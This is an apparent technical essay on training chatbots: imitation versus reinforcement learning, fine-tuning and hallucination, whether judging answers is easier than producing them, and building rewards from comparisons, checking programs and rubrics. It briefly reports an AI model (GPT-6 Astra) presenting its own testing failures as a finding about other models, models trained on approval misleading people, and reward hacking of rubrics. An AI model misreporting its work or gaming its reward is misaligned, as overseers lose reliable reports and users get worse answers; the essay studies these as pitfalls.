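*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reexamines the argument for the case where the copier trains on log loss, the sum of −log π that supervised fine-tuning lowers. It shows that the copier's shortfall relative to the expert need not depend on the length of the task.

Their proof counts the episodes in which the copier departs from the expert, whereas Ross and Bagnell's counts the steps. Suppose the copier would depart from the expert at least once in 10 of 1,000 conversations, each 20 steps long. If the total reward for a conversation lies between 0 and R, those 10 conversations can lose at most R each, so the average shortfall across all 1,000 is at most 0.01R, however many steps go wrong in each of the 10.

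The older bound for the same setting, RTε, depends on how many mistakes each bad conversation contains. If each contains one mistake, the error rate per step is 0.05 percent and the bound is 0.01R. If every step in the bad conversations is a mistake, the error rate is 1 percent and the bound is 0.2R, although the copier still can't ruin more than 10 conversations. The quadratic result comes from combining a high error rate per step with only a few mistakes in each of many episodes, which good training on whole examples rules out.

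Log loss fits this way of counting because the logarithms of the step probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole episode. Lowering the sum therefore matches the model to the expert's complete episodes. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 8R log(2M/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and M is the number of candidate policies that training chooses among. With R at 1, 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ at 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.085, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand. A neural network has far too many possible settings to count, so the theory uses other measures of flexibility for it, but the role of length is the same.

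The result depends on several conditions:

- The model must be able to represent the expert's behaviour.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If every step had its own parameters, there would be more to learn in longer tasks.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. One score at the end of a conversation satisfies this. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to length, though still not with its square.
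- The fast improvement with n requires a consistent expert. If the expert chooses at random among several actions, the shortfall can shrink with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

Foster and colleagues varied the length of a simulated walking task and an Atari game from 50 to 500 steps, and the copier did no worse on the longer versions. They also trained a small language model to complete strings of nested brackets by copying an expert model of the same design. On this task, the copier fell further short of the expert as the strings got longer. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complicated rule, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity also rose with length.

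If the model can't represent the expert, the length of the text matters again. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) constructed cases in which a good model is available, but training on log loss picks one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to that length. They proved that no method that adds up a separate loss for each token can always avoid such a factor. A developer runs this risk when training a small model on answers from a much larger one, or from people who had information the model lacks.

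Compounding errors are therefore a poor general reason to prefer reinforcement learning for a chatbot. A developer who suspects them can compare the quality of the imitation-trained model's replies with that of its training examples, in short and long conversations of the same kind. If the gap widens with length, a DAgger-style round of corrections is worth trying before reinforcement learning, as long as an expert can make them.

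### The demonstrator's skill as a ceiling

A stronger objection is that perfect copying produces a chatbot with the same average quality as its examples, because log loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do. A developer can raise that average by removing weak examples, but someone still has to write the good ones.

Summarisation was an early test of this. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, calls copying human summaries a rough proxy for the quality people want. The researchers used Reddit posts that included short summaries by the people who wrote them. They fine-tuned some models to copy those summaries. They also had people compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and used it for reinforcement learning.

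Judges compared Reddit users' summaries of their own posts with summaries written by models. They preferred the summaries of a model with about 13 billion parameters, trained to copy the human ones, 43 percent of the time. They preferred those of a model a tenth that size, trained by reinforcement learning, 61 percent of the time. Part of this lead came from length, because the reinforcement-learning models wrote longer summaries and judges tended to like those. The human summaries were also easy to beat, since Reddit users write them without much care. On news articles, where the reference summaries were of a different kind, the same models came close to the human versions without any training on news.

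In 2022, OpenAI used the same method to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. Contractors wrote example answers for fine-tuning, then ranked the model's own answers for reinforcement learning. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and neither stage of training. That comparison combines the effects of both stages, so a comparison with models that had only the fine-tuning is more useful here. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to those models at every size tested.

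In January 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model without showing it examples of how to reason through a problem. It used GRPO, with a program that checked final answers and the format of the response. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of single attempts that were correct rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The experiment shows that a developer can do without a curated set of demonstrations, but the base model had presumably read plenty of worked mathematics in pretraining, so a model may still need to have seen some.

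R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable solutions and then applied reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also found a case where training on examples worked better than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's solutions got 72.6 percent on the same competition, while a base model of that size trained directly with reinforcement learning got 47.0 percent. How well a model can do by learning from examples depends on the best demonstrator available, which may be another model. The developer of a small chatbot can often get demonstrations from a stronger model that already does the task well, if that model's terms of use allow it.

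### Examples that teach a model to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the work on ChatGPT, argued in a 2023 talk that examples can teach a model to make things up. The news site The Decoder reported his argument with this example: "What was the Han Solo spin-off film called?", answered correctly with *Solo*. The example teaches the model to report what it knows if it learned the title in pretraining, but otherwise it teaches the model to confidently name a film it knows nothing about. The answer is correct either way, and the person who wrote the example can't tell which case applies.

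Demonstrations can also train a model to withhold answers it knows. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) describes this happening when a writer who doesn't know an answer puts "I don't know". A mismatch in knowledge can also arise when a small model trains on the answers of a larger one that knows more.

The problem goes beyond facts. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a model trained to copy demonstrations in effect guesses what the demonstrator knew, then acts as confidently as if it knew it too. Suppose the example replies for cover letters come from an experienced recruiter, who can tell from the phrasing what sort of job each applicant wants and so shortens the letter without asking. A model that can't tell will also learn to shorten the letter without asking, although it would do better to ask.

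Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, took up the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) as a possible answer to why demonstrations aren't sufficient. Under reinforcement learning, the model answers from what it knows and the judge marks the result, so the writer no longer has to know what the model knows. But the marks have to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs p. A model that is right with probability c expects

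c − p(1 − c)

from answering, which is above zero only if c is greater than p/(1 + p). With p at 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. With p at 0, it should always guess. The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that common ways of scoring models do set p to 0, and so they teach guessing without any demonstrations.

OpenAI's figures from 2022 are also evidence against treating reinforcement learning as a cure for made-up information. On tasks where answers should have used only a text the user supplied, GPT-3 made up information in about 41 percent of answers, and InstructGPT, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so in about 17 percent. The version with only supervised fine-tuning did so in about 8 percent.

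*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) later tested part of Schulman's argument by varying how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts the model did not know. The model learned those examples more slowly than the others. As it learned them, its wrong answers to questions about things it had known before increased linearly.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They asked a model each question many times to find out which facts it could recall, then fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts it could recall and 8,000 it could not. They tested it on other facts that it could recall before fine-tuning. The figures are for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

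| Fine-tuning | New facts learned | Correct on other facts it had known |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | none in training | 95.8% |

In the first case, the model learned the question-and-answer format within one or two passes through the data, and its score on the other facts peaked at 93 percent. The score fell by about 15 points only later, as the model learned the unknown facts.

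If the model had simply learned to guess, training on any unknown facts should have caused similar forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with facts about invented places. When the places had realistic names, the model forgot real facts, and it forgot more as the number of invented facts grew. After learning that a city called Bergadena is in Greece, for example, it made mistakes about Milan. When the places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between similar facts inside the model.

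This leaves part of Schulman's argument untested, because the experiments counted a hallucination only when the model got something wrong that it had previously got right. Schulman was concerned with whether a model learns to bluff, instead of admitting ignorance, on questions it never knew the answer to. The results do show that much of the harm from unfamiliar examples has another cause, which a developer can treat without reinforcement learning. When Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, much like the KL penalty, the drop shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

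They found the same pattern in ordinary instruction data. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset lowered the model's factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, and the penalty reduced the drop to 1.7 points.

### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about what makes a good answer. In the summarisation study, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time on which of two summaries was better.

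A model that copies examples reproduces such disagreement in the same proportions. Suppose half the writers who supply examples would ask the cover-letter user about the job and the other half would shorten the letter without asking. A model that copies them perfectly asks half the time, although under the earlier invented numbers it should always ask. Scores for finished conversations provide information about which half is right, which the examples don't, even if no single writer had enough evidence to decide.

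Disagreement among writers is a weaker objection to using demonstrations when it is only about taste. If some writers like short paragraphs and others like long ones, their scores will be as divided as their examples, and training on the average score will favour whatever the majority likes. An editor can resolve this with less work by picking one style and revising the examples to match. This also makes the demonstrator more consistent, which reduces the number of examples needed, according to Foster and colleagues' analysis.

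### When examples are enough

Examples are usually enough when the difficult part is the form of the answer. A company may want every complaint answered with an apology, a case number and a next step, or every product description written in its house style. Its staff already write such answers well, so the model only has to match them, and it needs no new knowledge if the facts are in the prompt. A modest number of examples can be enough. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on 1,000 varied, high-quality examples made a model follow instructions about as well as much larger models.

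A developer can check whether good answers can be specified or demonstrated before collecting many examples. The developer first writes the best rules possible and puts them in the prompt. If the model's answers are then good enough, no training is necessary. If they are not, two experts each write answers to the same 100 prompts, and judges compare these with the model's answers without knowing which is which.

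If the judges prefer the experts' answers in, say, 80 percent of comparisons, fine-tuning on the experts' examples is the natural next step. If the result is close to 50 percent, copying these experts is unlikely to improve the average answer. With 100 comparisons the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a result of 55 percent is indistinguishable from a tie. Comparing the two experts' answers with each other is also useful. Where they differ on substance, such as whether to ask a question first, the developer needs evidence about outcomes before choosing which expert to copy.

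The developer needs to check the examples for facts the model doesn't know, and can do this by asking the model about each fact ten times in different words. If the model never gives the right answer, the fact should go in the prompt, or the example should show the model saying that it doesn't know or asking the user.

After the developer fine-tunes the model on a few hundred examples, the judges repeat the comparison on new prompts. If they still prefer the experts' answers but the model improves with each added batch of examples, the obvious next step is to collect more. If the model's answers are now as good as the experts' but still not good enough, the developer needs better demonstrators, or judges who can recognise when an answer is better than any the experts wrote.

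## Checking whether answers are easier to judge than to produce

Reinforcement learning can make a chatbot answer better than its demonstrators only if someone can recognise answers better than the ones they wrote. The third condition is therefore that judging an answer is easier than producing a good one. This difference in difficulty is the generation-verification gap. "Easier" can mean at least four things, and a task can have a gap in one sense but not in another.

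### Easier in what sense

A program may need less computation to check an answer than to find one, as with a Sudoku. Judging may also take less skill. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. Sometimes judging may take less time but just as much skill. A doctor might take ten minutes to review a diagnosis that took a colleague two hours, but only because both have the same training.

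In the fourth sense, judging is easier to learn than producing. If the rule for recognising a good answer is simpler than the rule for producing one, a model can learn to recognise good answers from less data. In the backflip experiment, a reward model learned to recognise the movement from comparisons that took a person less than an hour, while the robot needed far more practice to perform it.

A developer who hires people to judge answers needs judging to take less time or skill than writing the answers. A developer who trains a reward model needs the model to be able to learn the rule behind the judgments from the comparisons available. Jokes may meet only the first condition. Almost anyone can tell within seconds whether a joke made them laugh, but nobody can write down the rule, and a reward model may need a great many examples to learn it.

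These comparisons all assume that the judge is reliable enough to be useful. If someone judges legal briefs quickly but no more accurately than a coin toss, their speed is not evidence that briefs are easier to judge than to write.

### Sudoku and P versus NP

Computer scientists study the first sense of the gap by asking whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes".

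A correctly completed grid proves that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. To check the grid, a program looks at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, each with nine digits, for a total of 243 look-ups. A puzzle with 50 blanks has 9⁵⁰ ways to fill them, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Good programs rule out nearly all of these without trying them and solve a newspaper puzzle in well under a second, so the theory is about larger grids. With N rows, checking takes about 3N² look-ups, but for every known method of solving, the worst-case number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of N. If P equals NP, a quick method exists that nobody has found. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but no one has proved it.

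The theory of P and NP proves little about whether essays or advice are easier to judge than to produce, though it is sometimes offered as a reason to expect such a gap everywhere. P and NP apply only to problems with an exact rule for what counts as a solution. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of choosing the best fridge for one's own long-term values. The commenter has no idea how to write a program that would recognise the right fridge, even with unlimited computing power. As another commenter replied, this means that choosing a fridge isn't a computational problem, so the theory doesn't apply to it.

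Even for exact problems, NP includes only some of the questions people want answered. A driver can check that a delivery route is under 100 kilometres by adding up the distances, but checking that no shorter route exists may require searching through the alternatives. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best wording of a letter, or to confirm that a contract contains no traps, needs the second kind of check. The theory also describes how effort grows with the size of the problem, which matters little for a one-page cover letter.

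One lesson from NP that applies to chatbots is that evidence makes an answer easier to check. Someone who wants to know whether 10,403 is the product of two primes has to search for them, but someone who is also given the factors 101 and 103 can multiply them and check that each is prime. Similarly, a chatbot's summary of a contract is easier to judge if it quotes the clause behind each statement.

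### Leike's case and Wentworth's reply

Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Leike, a co-author of the backflip paper, worked at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The plan was for AI systems to produce alignment research while people, helped by other AI systems, focused on evaluating it. A chatbot developer also needs evaluation to be easier than generation, though on a smaller scale.

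Leike gave everyday examples, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in and shoppers who can compare phones without being able to build one. Employers also spend far less time assessing work than their staff spend doing it. His only example with figures is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject.

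Chance could account for much of the 77 percent agreement. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5 percent of them, and against that baseline 77 percent is about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Committees can also agree because they share a prejudice. Still, the result shows that 12 hours of reading gives some information about 1,000 hours of work, and Leike reports higher agreement, 94 percent, on accepting the papers that reviewers rated highest.

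Wentworth uses shopping to argue that results are often hard to judge. Wentworth predicts that research into almost any ordinary household item, such as a keyboard, a carpet or a fridge, would turn up a flaw that the buyer would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice such flaws because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth has also argued that people overestimate how easy checking is because they tend to delegate the tasks whose results they can check.

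Leike's own examples partly support this. Leike says that any sport worth watching is easier to judge than to play, since otherwise nobody would hold competitions. Sports are therefore selected for being easier to judge, which makes them a poor guide to activities that weren't chosen for an audience. Leike also mentions that buyers would need laboratory equipment to judge the quality of nutritional supplements, and that the market is full of poor products.

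Judging can still be easier than producing when some flaws stay hidden. A person who buys a fridge with a noisy compressor still could not have built a better one. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that almost anything looks improvable after enough research, so the useful question is how much research it takes. The general dispute matters less for a chatbot developer than for Leike's plan, because the developer needs a gap on only one task and can measure it.

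### The halting problem and the right to send an answer back

Wentworth also gives a mathematical example in which producing an answer is easier than checking one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

Commenters answered that nobody has to judge arbitrary programs. If someone asks for a program that halts and gets one whose behaviour is unclear, they can send it back and ask for a plainer one. One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, the person can ask for more sand instead of finding a more precise ruler.

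During training, a judge can give zero reward to any answer it can't follow, and the model will learn to write answers the judge can follow. Some good answers will go unrewarded, which slows training, and if the judge rejects nearly everything, the model will have almost nothing to learn from. But rejecting too many answers usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones.

The reply does not deal with answers that look clear but are wrong. Wentworth responded that an adversary would look for exactly these, so borderline cases are not the main worry. Leike accepts that answers designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it. This matters even if a chatbot doesn't intend to deceive, because training favours whatever the judge accepts. Researchers have found that models trained on human approval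 misled people.

Some commenters therefore proposed adding a critic, a model that searches for flaws so that a person can confirm them. Finding a security hole in a program is hard, but confirming one that somebody points out is usually easy. Leike cites an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they did unaided. Another commenter objected that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left.

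### Ranking answers and certifying them

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing ranking, which means deciding which of several answers is better, with certifying, which means deciding that an answer is good enough to rely on. Leike's shopper ranks two phones, while Wentworth's buyer wants to know that a keyboard has no serious flaw. That buyer may be able to rank two keyboards without knowing that both will hurt the wrists.

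Certifying gets harder as good answers get rarer. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of good answers and 5 percent of bad ones. If p is the model's success rate, the share of accepted answers that are good is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

| Success rate | Accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A judge who is reliable enough to certify easy work is nearly useless for certifying hard work, although its own error rates haven't changed.

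The same judge may still be good enough for training if its mistakes are random, meaning that it might accept a bad answer once and reject the same answer the next time. A good answer then receives an average reward of 0.95 and a bad one 0.05, whatever the success rate. Over many samples, GRPO therefore pushes the model towards the good answers.

If the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, ranking fails as well. Suppose 1 percent of the model's answers are good and the judge always accepts the same 5 percent of bad answers, perhaps because they cite a convincing but irrelevant law. The accepted answers then include about five bad ones for every good one. They all earn a reward of 1, so the best policy under the usual KL-penalized objective raises their probabilities by the same factor. The judge would accept almost every answer from the trained model, but about five in six would be wrong.

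Ranking also can't remove a flaw that every answer shares. If all the model's answers leave out the same tax deadline, none can rank higher for including it. A developer who wants to use a ranking judge therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes, as well as how many.

### Wei's verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

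- **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed.** Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale.** Judges can check many solutions at once.
- **Low noise.** The score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward.** It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The first four properties determine how many useful scores a developer can collect. The fifth matters because right-or-wrong scoring gives a near miss the same score as nonsense. It isn't essential, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly on whether final answers were correct, and Wei notes that averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems gives a continuous measure.

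For some tasks, judging an answer is little or no easier than producing one. According to Wei, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test.

A developer can often make answers easier to judge by doing some work in advance. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to solve a problem and 5 minutes to check someone else's solution. Checking 64 sampled solutions would take 320 minutes. If the expert instead solves the problem once and records the answer, a program can check all 64 almost instantly, and thousands more as training goes on. Test cases similarly let a program check code.

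Such preparation helps only where the answer key is available. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that include their own tests, such as coding tasks with test cases, from problems that a judge can check only with privileged information, such as the official answers to a mathematics competition. Developers can train on both kinds. After release, though, users ask questions that have no answer key, so a developer who wants to sample several answers and return the best one would need another judge.

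This is a loose law. Nobody has a scale for measuring verifiability, so nobody can test whether the relationship is proportional. The prediction covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so a defender can explain away any failure by calling the task impossible. Wei cites as evidence that AI has solved most benchmarks, but adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which is the selection effect that worries Wentworth.

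Agreement about quality isn't strictly necessary either. OpenAI's training on comparisons of summaries worked even though its own researchers often disagreed about which was better. The five properties are best read as things that make training cheaper and safer.

### Mathematics and office work in 2026

Events since Wei's post seem to strongly support it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open math problems within a few months. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

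Mathematics has most of the properties on Wei's list. Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, and a program can check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the 372 results OpenAI released in one day in October came with a complete Lean proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is usually far less work than following the proof.

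AI is also making more mathematics checkable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which humans had taken centuries to find.

Progress on office work has been less complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models 11 of its own work tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee.

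The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six recent models met the employee standard. A model that falls short might still recognise work that meets the standard, but a developer would have to test this before using the model as a judge.

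A third result falls between the two. Epoch asked models to invent a training method and improve a numerical score. The score was harder to verify than it sounds, because each one required a training run and results varied by chance from run to run. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours. After an adjustment for training time, the better model achieved 15 percent of the gain from a method that human researchers had published.

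Both models also repeated nearly identical runs, which let chance inflate their scores. If a useless method's scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 on average. A task can have an objective score and still lack two of Wei's properties, speed and low noise.

All this fits the law, but mathematics and office work differ in many other ways. Mathematics is almost entirely text, and models read a lot of it in pretraining, whereas Epoch's tasks require models to use tools and learn an organisation's habits. In the training-method task, newer models that had probably read the published method still failed to match it, so slow and noisy scoring can't be the whole explanation.

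The two sets of figures also measure success differently. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results for roughly 9 percent of them. That rate is remarkable for open problems, where a checker can discard the failures, but it would be too low for an employee, because someone would have to read and reject the rest of the work. Easy checking therefore helps after training as well as during it, and these results don't show how much each contributed to the success.

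Some evidence also goes against a strict reading of the law. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. Models are also getting better at work that people have to grade by hand.

A proper test would be to train the same model for the same time on tasks that differ only in how easy they are to check. Researchers have run small experiments of this kind by deliberately removing the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and judging it.

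### Five chatbot tasks compared

The rough ratings below apply Wei's five properties to tasks that a chatbot developer might consider. They assume that the developer has already prepared any answer keys or tests.

| Task | Objective truth | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a mathematics problem with a known answer | High | High | High | High | Low |
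| Writing a function that has thorough tests | High | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Answering a question from a supplied document | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Shortening a cover letter | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Advising someone whether to change careers | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The function gets only a medium rating for noise because code can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. Its reward can be the share of tests passed, though code that passes nine tests out of ten isn't always nearly right. For the question about a document, a judge can look up the relevant passage, but needs a minute or two and may overlook an exception on another page.

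A recruiter can rank two cover letters quickly, which explains the high rating in the last column. Whether a letter wins an interview also depends on the other applicants and the employer's mood, so even a good letter often fails. A developer can simplify the judging by having a program check the length and a model check that the new letter adds no false claims, so that people judge only how persuasive it is.

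Career advice is much harder to judge, because the outcome takes years to appear and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. A developer could instead reward the chatbot for asking about savings and mentioning the risks. This is easy to check, but it trains the chatbot to give advice that looks thorough, whether or not it is good.

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because a low rating can rule out a task on one criterion and hardly matter on another. Mathematics does well despite its low rating for continuous reward, but if people can't agree on what a good answer is, checking answers faster will not help.

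A developer can use about 40 prompts to measure how much easier it is to judge answers to a particular task than to produce them. Someone who does the task well writes an answer to each prompt and records the time. An expert then writes a second version of each answer that contains a serious mistake. People as skilled as the judges the developer can afford to hire choose the better version, without being told which is which, and also record their time.

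Suppose writing an answer takes 40 minutes, and the judges choose correctly for 36 of the 40 prompts after about 4 minutes each. Judging is then about 90 percent accurate and takes about a tenth of the time, which is a useful saving. If the judges also have less training than the writer, judging takes less skill too. But if they can choose correctly only by first working out their own answer, judging saves neither time nor skill.

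If the judges choose correctly for only 24 of the 40, they may be guessing, since random guesses would get at least 24 right about one time in seven. The developer can then require the chatbot to cite its evidence, split the task into parts that are easier to check, or hire more skilled judges, and repeat the test.

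## Turning judgements into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every answer, but judges rarely produce one directly. A recruiter may say only that one letter is better than another, and a program that tests code returns a list of passes and failures. Developers usually build the reward from human comparisons, programs that check answers, written rubrics or model judges.

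| Source of reward | When it fits | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | People can recognise the better answer but can't list the reasons, as with tone or humour | The reward model also learns raters' habits, such as preferring longer answers |
| Checking program | The answer is known, or tests can run | It rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, or passes code with faults that the tests miss |
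| Written rubric | Experts can list what a good answer needs, although many different answers would do | It leaves out faults that nobody thought to list |
| Model judge | A model can already recognise good answers from a description | It may agree with other models more than with people |

Developers often combine these sources. A rubric, for example, needs someone to apply it, and during training that is nearly always a model judge.

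### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Two recruiters who agree that one letter is better may still give it 6 and 8 out of 10, so developers usually ask for comparisons instead of marks. The Bradley-Terry model converts comparisons into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

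With scores of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so raters prefer the first answer about 73 percent of the time. Scores of 10 and 9 give the same result, because only the difference matters. A 2 on one prompt may therefore be no better than a 1 on another. This doesn't matter in GRPO, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

To make a reward model, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. They then train it on pairs to lower

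loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is 2.7 times as strong. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

Raters can also rank several answers at a time. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Many of these pairs share an answer, so OpenAI processed all the pairs from a prompt together, which the RLHF Book says reduced overfitting.

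The formula puts all answers on one scale. If raters prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, it predicts that they prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. It can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If half the raters strongly prefer short letters and half strongly prefer long ones, short and long letters get equal scores, just as they would if no rater had a preference.

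A reward model that is good at picking the better of two answers may still struggle to pick the best of several. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested both. One purpose-built reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the more helpful of two answers 78 percent of the time, but ranked the best answer above all the others only 63 percent of the time. GPT-4's judgements determined which choices counted as correct, and they agreed with those of human raters on about 75 percent of such pairs.

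### Programs that check answers

Programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. Programs that compare a final answer with a known one mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". In mathematics, at least 99 percent of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 7 to 14 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, they rejected 42 to 65 percent of correct answers.

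Tests for code more often err the other way, by accepting programs that fail on untested inputs. Adding tests helps only if the new tests are sound. In an audit by Rajan that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62 percent of the repair tests that models wrote rejected the correct solution.

A developer can reduce wrong rejections by having a small model review only the answers that the program rejects, as Xu and colleagues did in *TinyV*. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent longer. However, the small model's rate of wrong acceptances is unknown, and such a model could undo the program's main advantage by accepting bad answers.

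### Rubrics

A rubric breaks quality down into criteria that a judge can check separately. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight w, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge's verdict g is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

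R = (Σ₊ w g + Σ₋ |w| (1 − g)) / Σ |w|,

where Σ₊ covers the positive criteria and Σ₋ the negative ones.

A rubric for shortening a cover letter might give 3 for keeping the most relevant experience, 1 for staying under 200 words and −4 for adding a false claim. A 230-word letter that keeps the experience and invents nothing gets (3 + 0 + 4) / 8, or 0.875. A letter that meets both positive criteria but invents a qualification gets 0.5. An empty reply gets 0.625, because it is short and contains no false claims. The developer would have to add a rule that gives empty replies zero.

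*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) groups current methods by how much their criteria depend on the prompt. Anthropic's Constitutional AI applies one set of principles to every prompt. Newer methods use a separate rubric for each prompt, and some revise the criteria during training as the model's answers change. Revising the criteria can keep them relevant, but they may also drift from what the developer wanted.

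The gains in recent experiments are modest. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. The average score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The paper also used these 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the measured gains are probably a little too high.

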